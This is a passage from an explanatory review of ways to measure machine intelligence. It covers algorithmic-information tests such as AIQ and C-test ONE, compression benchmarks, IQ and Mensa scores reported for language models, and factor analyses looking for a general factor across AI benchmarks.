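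The programs are in BF, a language with only eight instructions, which move along a tape, change the number in a cell, read, write and loop. Almost any string of these symbols is a valid program, which makes random sampling easy. In each round the tester puts the agent's latest and earlier actions on an input tape and runs the program. The first symbol the program writes is the reward, and the second is the observation. For example, the program `,..` reads the agent's latest action and writes it twice, so the agent earns the most reward by always choosing the action with the highest number.

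Legg and Veness made several changes for practical reasons. They added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments could involve chance. They discarded any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a round, since it might never finish. They also dropped Υ's limit on total reward, because they had no way to check whether a program respected it. Instead, they used fixed-length sessions without discounting.

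The tester runs each program twice, once with the sign of every reward reversed, so an agent that acts at random averages zero, which serves as the baseline. An extra bit at the start of the program switches the reversal on or off. With it on, the environment in the example rewards the lowest action instead of the highest.

Most of the agents played in 10,000 sampled programs. Monte Carlo AIXI, the version of AIXI that runs on ordinary computers, played in fewer because it needs so much computation. In sessions of 100,000 rounds, the agents finished in this order, from lowest to highest:

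1. Random, which scored zero.
2. Freq, which tracks the average reward of each action and ignores its observations.
3. Q(0), the basic form of Q-learning.
4. Q(λ), a more general form of the same algorithm.
5. HLQ(λ), which also adjusts its own learning rate.
6. Monte Carlo AIXI.

Legg and Veness expected this order, and it resembles the informal ranking in Legg and Hutter's 2007 paper, where agents with better models of the environment also ranked higher. In shorter sessions every learning agent scored lower, and Monte Carlo AIXI no longer ranked first because its more elaborate model takes longer to learn. The other agents stayed in the same order. Session length, which is not a parameter of Υ, therefore partly determines which agent counts as more intelligent.

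Legg and Veness also varied the machine by changing the number of symbols on the tape from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, using more cells for each observation, swapping the order of reward and observation, and allowing more computing time. These changes made no qualitative difference to the results, although agents learned more slowly when there were more possible actions and observations. This is encouraging, but all the variants are still BF, so the results don't show what would happen on a machine that favoured lists or logical rules. Legg and Veness call their results a single data point and say that other reference machines need testing.

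Nearly 40 percent of the valid programs in the sample had ten symbols or fewer, but a substantial share had more than 20. Legg and Veness found programs with fewer than five symbols uninteresting and many environments with 30 symbols incomprehensible. A complicated environment is not necessarily a good test, and some of these may have been closer to noise than to a hard puzzle.

A later replication, *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018), obtained similar scores for Freq and the three forms of Q-learning but different ones for Monte Carlo AIXI. The ranking of the simpler agents therefore looks reliable, but the top score originally reported for Monte Carlo AIXI looks less so. In *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems* (2018), Vadinský judged AIQ the most suitable candidate for a practical intelligence test, despite its known limitations.

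Few AI developers have used any of these tests. Hernández-Orallo (2020) acknowledges in *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test* that the adoption of tests based on algorithmic information theory "has been very limited". One likely reason is that AIQ measures learning from reward with no prior knowledge, whereas the most successful AI systems are now first trained on an enormous amount of text.

### Compression as a test

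A system that predicts well can also compress well. Arithmetic coding stores data in about as many bits as the system's log loss on the data, so the size of the compressed file measures how well the system predicted the data.

Hutter has offered a prize since 2006 for compressing a large sample of Wikipedia without losing any of it. The decompression program counts towards the size, since otherwise an entrant could hide the text inside it. This rule excludes large language models, which predict text very well but are larger than the current one-gigabyte file. A model with 14 billion parameters takes up about seven gigabytes even when each parameter is stored in four bits.

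People have long argued about whether compression amounts to intelligence. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe report the objection that some people everyone considers intelligent excel only at particular things. Defenders reply that finding patterns requires memory, to store and match observations, and deduction, to check that a theory is consistent. But a compressor never has to choose an action, so a compression test, like the C-test, doesn't test that ability.

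Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The KoLMogorov Test*, ask language models to compress a sequence of numbers by writing the shortest program that prints it. One example is a 592-bit sequence made of several runs, such as 110, 113, 116 and so on up to 173, together with some arbitrary numbers. The standard compression program gzip could not shrink it. A language model with arithmetic coding needed 416 bits, not counting the model itself. A program that described each run by its start, end and step needed 320 bits, including 181 for the arbitrary numbers.

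A wrong answer can't pass by luck, because the test checks whether the program prints the sequence. Some sequences were natural data, taken from speech recordings, Wikipedia text and human DNA, and others came from randomly generated programs. On the natural data, programs written by Llama-3.1-405B failed to reproduce the sequence 78 percent of the time, and those written by GPT-4o failed 40 percent. Both models date from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence about current systems.

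Yoran and colleagues also trained much smaller models on a million random programs and their outputs. The smaller models beat the large ones on new artificial sequences of the same kind but struggled with real data, so high scores on the artificial sequences reflected training on that kind of sequence more than a general ability to find patterns.

They argue that the test can never saturate, because no general method can find the shortest program for any given sequence. This claim is slightly too strong. Every sequence has a shortest program, so scores on a fixed set must eventually stop improving, although incomputability means it may be impossible to tell when they have. But testers can always move on to longer sequences.

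### The C-test for language models

In October 2026, Hernández-Orallo published C-test ONE, a new version of the C-test that uses a language model as the reference machine. The "programs" are English descriptions, such as "the first letter of the chemical symbol of each element", which generates H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, N, N. Each description is scored as −log₂ of the probability that the reference model gives to its words, so familiar phrases score lower than odd ones.

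An item's difficulty is the size of the smallest hint that lets the reference model continue the sequence, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model processes in doing so. The model reads the visible part of the sequence first. If it can then continue 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 without help, the hint size is zero.

This set-up lets a weak model grade questions that much stronger ones can't answer, because applying a rule is easier than discovering it. Another model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, wrote the rules, generated the sequences and looked for rival rules of similar complexity. It produced 151 items. Of these, 107 gave consistent answers, and 71 of those had no serious rival rule. The final test consisted of the 51 items that the main reference model, Qwen3-14B, could continue when given a suitable hint.

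Twelve language models then had to give the next five terms of each sequence. Across all of them, difficulty and success had a rank correlation of −0.79. The estimated abilities of ten of the models correlated at 0.76 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many other benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model on this test, had a fitted success rate above two thirds for items up to 129 bits and below one third for items above 190 bits. The hardest item was 380 bits, so the scale could measure stronger models, although few items lie in that upper range.

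Gemini 3.6 Flash also took the test, and its fitted success rate fell below one third at 168 bits. Evidently, a model can write rules that it usually cannot work out from their output.

The running time hardly affects these results, since even 1,000 tokens add only about 10 bits. Without it, the correlation is −0.78 instead of −0.79. A much cruder measure, the improbability of the visible sequence under the reference model, already gives a correlation of −0.68.

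Hernández-Orallo also proposes using the number of bits as an absolute scale for AI progress, where each additional bit doubles the search. Taken literally, the 60-bit gap between Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would mean a billion billion times as much blind search. Neither model searches blindly, so the scale is better for ordering items than for measuring how much more capable one model is than another.

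He repeated the analysis with two other reference models, which gives some rare evidence of how much the choice of machine matters in practice. The table shows the difficulty, in bits, at which each model's fitted success rate falls to two thirds:

| Model tested | Qwen3-14B as reference | Qwen3-8B as reference | Phi-4 as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 129 | 194 | 125 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 119 | 176 | 128 |
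| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69 | 88 | 59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 59 | 89 | 71 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 8 | 9 | 8 |

Changing the reference model reverses the close comparisons but not the large differences. GPT-5.6 Sol is ahead of Claude Opus 5 with either Qwen model as the reference and slightly behind with Phi-4. Claude Haiku 4.5 beats Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite by ten bits with Qwen3-14B and loses by twelve with Phi-4. Each reference model also certified a different set of 32 to 51 items, so some of these reversals may be due to chance.

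Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that English descriptions make his test depend on culture, mostly Western culture, but defends this as a convenience that testers can change by using other models. SuperARC, which Alberto Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues published in 2026, instead uses mostly strings of 0s and 1s, where general knowledge doesn't help. According to Hernández-Orallo, its main finding is that language models asked for the pattern behind a sequence mostly return the equivalent of "print the sequence". He objects that SuperARC does not check for rival continuations and that its narrow format made the finding unsurprising, though SuperARC competes with his own test.

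C-test ONE can partly separate knowledge from reasoning because Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote its rules to specification, with up to three facts to recall and up to seven operations on them. This roughly follows the distinction between crystallised and fluid ability in people. The models tended to fail on rules that required many operations but little recall.

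## IQ tests taken by machines

Some researchers have proposed giving machines tests designed for humans instead of building new ones such as the C-test. Psychologists have spent a century checking the human tests, which also come with a ready-made scale. In 2003 Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski proposed a research programme of this kind, called *psychometric AI*. They defined intelligence as excelling at all established, validated tests of intelligence. These include much more than IQ tests, such as tests of creativity and mechanical ability, so a system that can only continue number series does not qualify.

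The psychologist Douglas Detterman made a more specific offer in February 2011, just after IBM's Watson computer won the television quiz show *Jeopardy!* According to Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, he promised that he and the editorial board of the journal *Intelligence* would help write a new battery of tests for Watson and give it a real IQ score. The challenge had two levels, and the programmers would know the types of test in advance only at the first. Detterman said only a computer that passed the second level could be called truly intelligent. He doubted that anyone would accept the challenge soon.

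Dowe and Hernández-Orallo agree with Detterman that IQ tests are a better way to evaluate a machine than a chess match or a quiz, and more practical than the Turing test. But they point out that a very simple program had already done well on IQ tests.

### A program of 960 lines

Sanghi and Dowe published the program in 2003. It was a third-year undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester's work and about 960 lines of Perl code, including blank lines. They had noticed that most IQ questions come in a few formats, and they wrote routines for two of them.

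One routine finds a missing number or letter in a series by checking the series against a list of common rules:

| Series | Rule | Next number |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 10, 13, 16 | Add 3 | 19 |
| 3, 6, 12, 24 | Double | 48 |
| 3, 5, 9, 17, 33 | Double and subtract 1 | 65 |
| 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 | Add the last two numbers | 21 |
| 0, 1, 3, 6, 11, 19 | Add the last two numbers, then 2 more | 32 |

The other routine uses a stored list of 25,143 words to find a beginning or ending that completes two or more words, as *-ence* completes both *sci-* and *sil-*. The program has no routine for finding the odd one out, completing a matrix or comparing pictures, so Sanghi and Dowe gave it the score that random guessing would earn on those questions.

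The program still scored above the human average of 100 on some tests, including tests it had not seen before. It also did slightly better than people on the C-test, a result Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe as a "fatal torpedo" for their own research plan. They suggest it might qualify only for Detterman's first level, because its programmers knew the test formats. Nobody thought the program was intelligent, and its programmers had built it to show that conventional IQ tests are not suitable for machines.

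Detterman's board could surely have found tests that an average person passes and this program fails. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concede this and say they could probably find such tests themselves. But a better-funded team could then add routines for the new formats, and the board would have to replace the questions again. The same thing happens with CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Questions chosen this way separate people from the machines of a particular year, but that is no reason to think they measure intelligence.

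### What the tests take for granted

Ordinary IQ tests leave out questions that every adult answers correctly, because such questions can't distinguish between adults. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo argue that the tests therefore miss important parts of intelligence that nearly all people share. Tests for young children, people with intellectual disabilities and animals do cover some of these parts. Sanghi and Dowe's program lacked even basic abilities of this kind, such as recognising a chair or following a simple request.

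Dowe and Hernández-Orallo conclude that correlations found in people can't be carried over to machines. This undermines one possible repair to the tests, which is to rely on the questions that correlate most strongly with the general factor (*g*) in people. Arithmetic seems to support the repair, because it correlates relatively weakly with *g* and machines are very good at it. But series completion correlates strongly with *g*, and a student's program could do it. Reading distorted letters presumably has little to do with *g*, yet it was hard for the machines of 2011.

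Questions that are hard for people aren't necessarily hard for machines. A programmer can write a machine that fails the easy questions and answers the hard ones. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo call the idea of an average machine "ridiculous", because there is no population of machines from which to draw a representative sample.

### Language models take the Wechsler test

Language models are a harder case for this argument because their makers did not write them as a set of routines for IQ questions, and they can do many other things. They also do very well on the verbal parts of IQ tests. Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered* describes an early attempt, in which ChatGPT had to define words such as "gadget". "A thing like my phone" would earn one point, and "a small device or tool for a specific task" would earn two. ChatGPT got full marks on that question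 and the maximum score on two other verbal subtests.

Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, gave 11 subtests of the previous Wechsler adult test to six models from 2023 and 2024. They turned the questions into text or into text with images, and clinical psychologists scored the answers by the official rules. They left out the subtests that require hand movements, so they could not calculate a score for processing speed. The other three scores use the ordinary IQ scale:

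| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 | 145 | 50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |

GPT-4o's verbal score is 83 points higher than its perceptual score. This gap of more than five standard deviations would be extremely unusual in a healthy adult. The average of the two scores, about 100, does not accurately describe either ability.

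The working memory scores in the 150s are also less impressive than they look. One of the subtests asks people to repeat lists of up to nine digits they have just heard. A person has to remember the digits, while a language model still has the whole list in its input when it answers. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues warn that people and models may do the same task in very different ways.

Because so many scores were at the top or bottom of the human scale, the researchers wrote nine harder subtests, called the AIQ Benchmark, which is unrelated to Legg and Veness's test of the same abbreviation. Its digit lists have up to 1,600 items instead of nine. Gemini 1.5 Flash made many mistakes on them, but Gemini 3.0 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro made none, so models had already reached the ceiling of the new memory subtests when the paper appeared. On the vocabulary subtest, models found rare words about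 as easy as common ones, which supports Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's point about difficulty.

Two of the new subtests contain the same algebra in different forms. In an easy example, a scale balances with three yellow triangles on one side and three purple crosses on the other, and the model has to say what balances a single triangle. One subtest describes the scales in words and the other shows pictures of them. Each has 39 questions:

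| Model | Correct in words | Correct in pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35 | 27 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 37 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38 | 38 |

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues take the slower progress with pictures as a sign of an architectural bias towards language, and suggest that scaling alone may not produce balanced, human-like intelligence. Their newest results weaken that conclusion, because the gap closed within the same family of models. They also describe visual organisation as largely stagnant, although scores on its subtest, which asks what is missing from a picture, rose from 26 of 49 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 39 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models' abilities are still uneven, but the pattern in 2024 did not reliably predict the pattern in 2026.

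### Matrix puzzles without pictures

The early models had trouble with images, so researchers rewrote visual puzzles as text. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave GPT-3 problems modelled on Raven's matrices, with digits in place of shapes, and it did at least as well as a comparison group of university students. They also gave it analogies between strings of letters. For example, if *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, then *i j k l* should become *i j k m*.

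Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then altered the problems. In one version they supplied a shuffled alphabet, so that if *w* came after *l*, the answer would be *i j k w*. People handled the changes much better than the GPT models, which suggested that the models depended on familiar material. Webb and his colleagues replied that shuffling the alphabet changed more than the familiarity of the material, because it also tested whether a model could count along an unfamiliar list, a known weakness at the time. They found that a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code solved the altered problems.

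The best-known IQ scores for language models come from TrackingAI, a website run by Maxim Lott. He uses a 35-question matrix test published online by the Norwegian branch of Mensa, a society for people with IQs in the top two percent. In March 2024 he described each puzzle to the models in words. Best of AI's *AIs ranked by IQ; AI passes 100 IQ for first time* (2024) reports that GPT-4 averaged 13 correct answers, for an IQ of 85, and that Claude 3 did best. Lott wrote in his own post of the same title that GPT-4 had been "unscoreable" before he put the puzzles into words. To check whether a model did better than chance, he compared it with a million simulated random guessers.

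Describing a puzzle in words makes it easier in one respect, because a good description already picks out which features of the shapes matter. A person who takes the test has to notice those features without that help.

Lott later added an offline test, with questions that he has kept off the internet. These are some of the scores that news reports give for the two tests:

| Date | Model | Public test | Offline test |
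|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | GPT-4o | 95 | 64 |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | 106 | 97 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 136 | 116 |
| Spring 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 141 | |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 145 or 150 | |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | | 130 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | | 136 |

The 2025 scores come from CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*, which reports each as an average of the model's seven most recent attempts. TrackingAI published no margin of error and did not explain how it converted raw scores to the IQ scale. A moving average could explain why GPT-5.4 Pro's score is 145 in VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* but 150 in CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test*.

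The July scores come from ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol was among the first models to score above 130 offline, and the versions of GPT-5.6 given the puzzles as images did as well as those given verbal descriptions, so the help of a description no longer explains these models' scores. A year earlier, that help could account for much of a score. According to CryptoSlate, o1 Pro scored 122 on the public test when given the puzzles in words and 86 when given them as images.

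### Three ways to score 136

A score of 136 would put a person above about 99 percent of the population. Three models have received this score by quite different routes:

| Model | Date | Questions | Conversion to an IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | Mensa Norway's public puzzles | Scale with a human average of 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | Twelve AI benchmarks | Curves set by hand |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | TrackingAI's unpublished puzzles | Scale with a human average of 100 |

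According to VentureBeat, GPT-5.5's IQ score comes from AI IQ, a website by the engineer Ryan Shea, rather than from an IQ test. The site groups benchmarks into abstract reasoning, mathematics, programming and academic knowledge. Shea drew a curve for each benchmark to convert a percentage into an IQ, and the site averages the four groups. There is no norm group, so the curves depend on Shea's judgement of how hard each benchmark is, and steeper curves would have produced a different IQ from the same answers. The site covers a wider range of work than matrix puzzles do, so it may be more useful to someone choosing a model.

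A machine's IQ can also be estimated from how few people could match its performance. Canary Institute's *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* applies this method to the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. About one American gets a perfect score every two years, and about 4.1 million Americans are born each year, so a perfect score is as rare as an IQ of 177. AI systems got perfect scores in July 2026, so the article gives them a "Math-IQ" of at least 177.

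The calculation treats everyone who never entered the contest as unable to match the winners, although most never trained for it. It also measures only mathematics, whereas IQ reflects how a person ranks across a mixture of tasks. The perfect scores are still strong evidence of mathematical ability, even without conversion to an IQ.

### Memorised questions and familiar formats

Mensa Norway's puzzles have been on the web for years, so a language model's training data could include the questions or discussions of the answers.

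The offline test is meant to prevent this. In April 2025, all three models in the table scored lower on it than on the public test, by 9 points for Llama 4 Maverick, 20 for o3 and 31 for GPT-4o. Exposure to the public questions is one explanation, but the offline questions may be harder, or TrackingAI may convert the scores differently. Giving both tests to the same group of people would show how much of the gap comes from the tests themselves.

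Memorised answers cannot account for the offline scores as easily. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reports that o1 got 25 of the 35 public questions right and stayed well ahead of other models on Lott's new ones. The best offline score in the table then rose from 116 to 136 in fifteen months. Results on other private questions provide similar evidence. For example, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 percent on semi-private puzzles in September 2026. Offline questions are not fully protected, however, because a tester has to send them to a company's servers every time its model takes the test.

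New questions can still follow a familiar format. Matrix puzzles use a limited set of rules, such as rotating a shape or adding a line at each step, and a model can learn them from published examples. CryptoSlate mentions this possibility for the offline test. The extreme case is Sanghi and Dowe's program, which solved series it had never seen by using rules Sanghi and Dowe had supplied.

A defender can fairly answer the charge that the score is fake by saying that learning rules from examples and applying them to new cases is part of intelligence, and that people practise too. But this doesn't justify comparing the score with people's scores, because the human norms come mostly from people who had seen few such puzzles. A person who had studied thousands of them before the test would also get a score that overstated their ability to handle something unfamiliar. Under Detterman's rules, the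 offline test resembles his first level more than his second, since any developer can find out what type of puzzle it contains.

### Human norms and their ceiling

The norms also assume human test conditions. CryptoSlate notes that a model receives the full question at once and has no limit on its processing speed. Models can also use far more computation on a puzzle than a person could in the time allowed. Jaš (2025) placed TrackingAI's scores on the human bell curve and found that recent models were often in the top tenth. The placement is correct, but the curve describes people who took the test under different conditions.

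At the top of the scale, the tests have too few questions and too few people to compare a model with. GPT-4 answered 13 questions correctly on the public test, which gave it an IQ of 85. o1 answered 25 correctly, which put it above nine people in ten, at an IQ of about 120. Each extra correct answer was therefore worth about three points. If that rate held, answering all 35 correctly would give an IQ of around 150, so GPT-5.4 Pro must have answered nearly every question correctly. The public test can't measure further progress or show which of two such models is better at matrix puzzles.

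A longer test would need more people to norm it. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145, or about three people in a sample of 2,020, the size used for the current Wechsler test. The publisher can extend the bell curve to higher scores, but it has almost nobody to check the extension against.

### Asking the question again

Small differences between models may also be due to chance. If a model answers 30 of 35 questions correctly, a different set of 35 questions of the same kind would typically change its result by about two correct answers, or six IQ points. Repeating the same test seven times reduces the variation caused by the model's lapses, but not the variation caused by the choice of questions. The four-point gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro's 141 and a score of 145 is therefore weak evidence that the higher-scoring model is better.

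A reliable score should also stay about the same when a question changes in ways that don't affect its meaning. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested this with 17 models and three questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality. The models' answers were fairly stable when the researchers reworded the items, but much less stable when they reversed the order of the answer options, especially for some of the smaller models.

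Jung and colleagues also compared the scores with what the models did in practice, for example by having them write reference letters for men and women and checking for sexist language. The questionnaire scores did not predict this behaviour, and for sexism and racism the relationship was sometimes the reverse of what was expected. IQ questions, unlike these attitude tests, have correct answers, so a capable model should answer them consistently. But matrix puzzles are also usually multiple-choice, and the finding is a good reason to shuffle the options before trusting a score. The questionnaires did correlate with one another as expected, which shows that a test can correlate with similar tests and still fail to predict behaviour.

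### How to read a low score and a high score

A low score shows that a system failed the questions in the form it received them, but not why it failed. Taken alone, o1 Pro's score of 86 would suggest below-average reasoning, but it scored 122 on the same test in words. Gemini 1.5 Flash, by contrast, did badly on the scale problems in both forms, so difficulty interpreting images can't be the whole explanation. To draw a conclusion about reasoning from a low score, testers need at least two versions of the problem, one of which avoids the suspected obstacle.

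A high score on new questions is evidence against the claim that language models can only repeat what they have read. It is also good evidence that a system can find and apply abstract rules in short, self-contained problems. For GPT-5.6, this now includes finding rules in images. Showing general ability also requires results from other kinds of work, and current models have plenty. For example, ETtoday describes developers using GPT-5.6 to build a working fluid simulation and fix a difficult bug, results that would be equally good evidence without an IQ test.

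Machines need separate tests for some abilities that IQ tests take for granted. One is answering everyday questions reliably, which an employer rarely has to check in a person with an IQ of 136. Google DeepMind released a test of this ability, called Humanity's First Exam, on 24 November 2026. *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability* (Levytam, 2026) describes it as a check on whether models answer simple questions consistently when a tester repeats them or changes them slightly. According to Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026), none of the 18 models tested got every version right every time, although the best solved nearly every type of task at least once. They evidently could do most of the tasks, but not dependably.

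## Whether machines have a general factor of intelligence

Psychologists use matrix puzzles because people who solve more of them also tend to do better at vocabulary, arithmetic and schoolwork. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 136 is informative about its other abilities only if scores on different tasks also correlate across AI systems. Since 2023, researchers have checked this by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. They nearly always find strong positive correlations between benchmarks. These correlations are harder to explain, because larger and newer models tend to be better at everything.

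### Factor analysis on four tests

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports the correlations between 12 tests across 591 language models. Three of the tests are enough to show how factor analysis works. HellaSwag tests whether a model can identify the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, GSM8K consists of school math word problems, and the US history test consists of questions about difficult historical passages.

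| | HellaSwag | GSM8K | US history |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| GSM8K | 0.58 | 1 | 0.67 |
| US history | 0.82 | 0.67 | 1 |

Factor analysis supposes that some unobserved quantity, the factor, influences every score. A test's *loading* is its correlation with the factor. If two tests have nothing in common except the factor, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings:

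correlation between two tests = loading of the first × loading of the second

Three correlations determine three loadings. Multiplying HellaSwag's two correlations and dividing by the third gives the square of its loading, 0.58 × 0.82 / 0.67 = 0.71, so the loading is 0.84. The same calculation gives loadings of 0.69 for GSM8K and 0.97 for US history. A squared loading is the share of a test's variance (the spread in its scores) that the factor accounts for. Here the shares are 71, 47 and 95 percent, which average 71 percent. Researchers report this average as the variance a factor explains.

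Three tests cannot show whether a single factor fits, because there are as many loadings to choose as correlations to match, but adding a fourth test makes a check possible. Ilić and Gignac also had a set of questions on statistics, algebra and econometrics, which correlated at 0.78 with US history. Dividing by US history's loading of 0.97 gives the new test a loading of 0.80. Multiplying that by GSM8K's loading of 0.69 predicts a correlation of 0.55 between the two mathematics tests, but the actual correlation was 0.80. These two tests evidently share something that the other two lack, and a researcher would add a second, narrower factor for it.

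Many studies of AI models instead use *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across the models. It counts all the variance, including variance specific to a single test, so its percentages are higher. On the three tests above, the first component accounts for 79 percent of the variance, compared with 71 percent for the factor.

### A loading belongs to a population

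Psychologists can swap one IQ test for another if both correlate well enough with *g*, the general factor of intelligence. Spearman called this principle the indifference of the indicator. It fails for machines if, as Dowe and Hernández-Orallo argued, they have no standard population, because a test's correlation with *g* can only be calculated across a population. The two researchers thought it unclear whether machines had a general factor at all.

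The correlation between two abilities depends on which machines are tested. Suppose half the machines in a study are chess programs that can't translate, and the other half are translation programs that can't play chess. Chess and translation then have a perfect negative correlation. If the researcher replaces these programs with language models of different sizes, the correlation becomes positive, even though no individual program has changed. The human population exists whether or not psychologists study it, but the population of machines depends on what engineers decide to build, which changes every few months.

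Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded that researchers should use theory rather than correlations to determine how well a task measures intelligence, as the C-test tries to do. Most researchers still calculate correlations, which is reasonable if they treat the result as describing one group of models at one time.

### Two unrelated skills that rise together

A second problem arises even when everyone agrees on the population. Suppose developers release four models at each of three levels of training compute, the amount of calculation used in training. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points to scores in both translation and geometry. At each level, the four models cover every combination of strong and weak in the two skills, so the skills are unrelated within that level.

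| Training compute | Translation scores | Geometry scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 15, 15, 25, 25 | 15, 25, 15, 25 |
| 10 units | 35, 35, 45, 45 | 35, 45, 35, 45 |
| 100 units | 55, 55, 65, 65 | 55, 65, 55, 65 |

The correlation between translation and geometry is zero within any row but 0.91 across all twelve models, where a single component would account for 96 percent of the variance. The component reflects a real effect, because compute raises both scores. But a developer who improved translation without adding compute would get no improvement in geometry, and a customer choosing between models of the same generation would learn nothing about one skill from the other.

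Real data have the same feature. The research group Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in its collection, and warns that a wide range of release dates raises such figures. One of its sources covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. The median correlation differed by only 0.11 between pairs of benchmarks on the same subject and pairs on different subjects. A general ability would produce that pattern, but so would compute in the toy case.

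### What the studies found

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), the first of the main studies, used results from a public collection of language-model tests. Ilić and Gignac followed with a much larger sample. In 2026, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reported similar analyses of later models.

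| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis | 82% by three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | 66% by a general factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | 75% by one factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 90% by one component |

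Burnell and colleagues interpreted their three factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, the basic skill of predicting text. Models with extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling. A change that helps one ability can apparently harm another, which doesn't fit well with the idea of a single ability. But 29 models is a very small sample for 27 tests. A standard index of how well the factors fitted the data was 0.70, and researchers usually want at least 0.95.

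In Ilić and Gignac's sample, every correlation between tests was positive, and the average was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. They point to features of the tests that could help explain the difference. Several tests had more than a thousand questions, which makes scores very reliable, and the average correlation among the six shortest tests was only 0.63. None of the tests covered spatial ability, so the set was narrower than a human IQ battery. They named their factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflected intelligence or just how much a model had absorbed in training.

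The number of parameters in a model correlated with this factor at 0.54, so size accounted for about 30 percent of the differences between models in this factor in a straight-line fit. Data and training methods could account for much of the rest.

Krakauer tested the toy case's explanation most directly. Release date alone accounted for between 47 and 72 percent of the variance on each benchmark. After he removed this trend, the first component still explained 77 percent of the remaining variance. In the toy case, removing the effect of compute would leave no correlation, so the trend can't explain all of the correlation between benchmarks. Compute could still explain more of it than the 77 percent figure suggests, because models released in the same month can differ enormously in compute.

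Krakauer has weaker evidence for the "fall" in his title. He divided the models by period and found that one component explained 92 percent of the variance in the year from March 2023, 80 percent in the middle of 2024, and 64 percent after that. The last figure comes from only four models, which he acknowledges is too few to confirm a change of structure, but he suggests that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have begun to specialise. A simpler explanation is that nearly all recent models score close to the maximum on older benchmarks, so their scores vary too little to correlate strongly.

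He also subtracted the first component from the scores. Most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, which he takes as a sign of specialised abilities hidden beneath the general one. However, the subtraction alone would produce a similar average. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights, so what remains of each model's five scores must add up to roughly zero, and five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25. It is more informative that competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with short programming tasks.

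### One number for every model

Most pairs of models from different years have few tests in common, because old tests become too easy and new ones start out too hard. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one scale by a method they call stitching. Each model gets a capability C, and each of 38 benchmarks gets a difficulty D and a slope α. A computer then adjusts all of these numbers to match 1,324 known scores as closely as possible:

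expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Ho and colleagues estimated a capability of 1.60 for the original GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, GPT-4 would be expected to score 17 percent and GPT-5 93 percent. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each of them.

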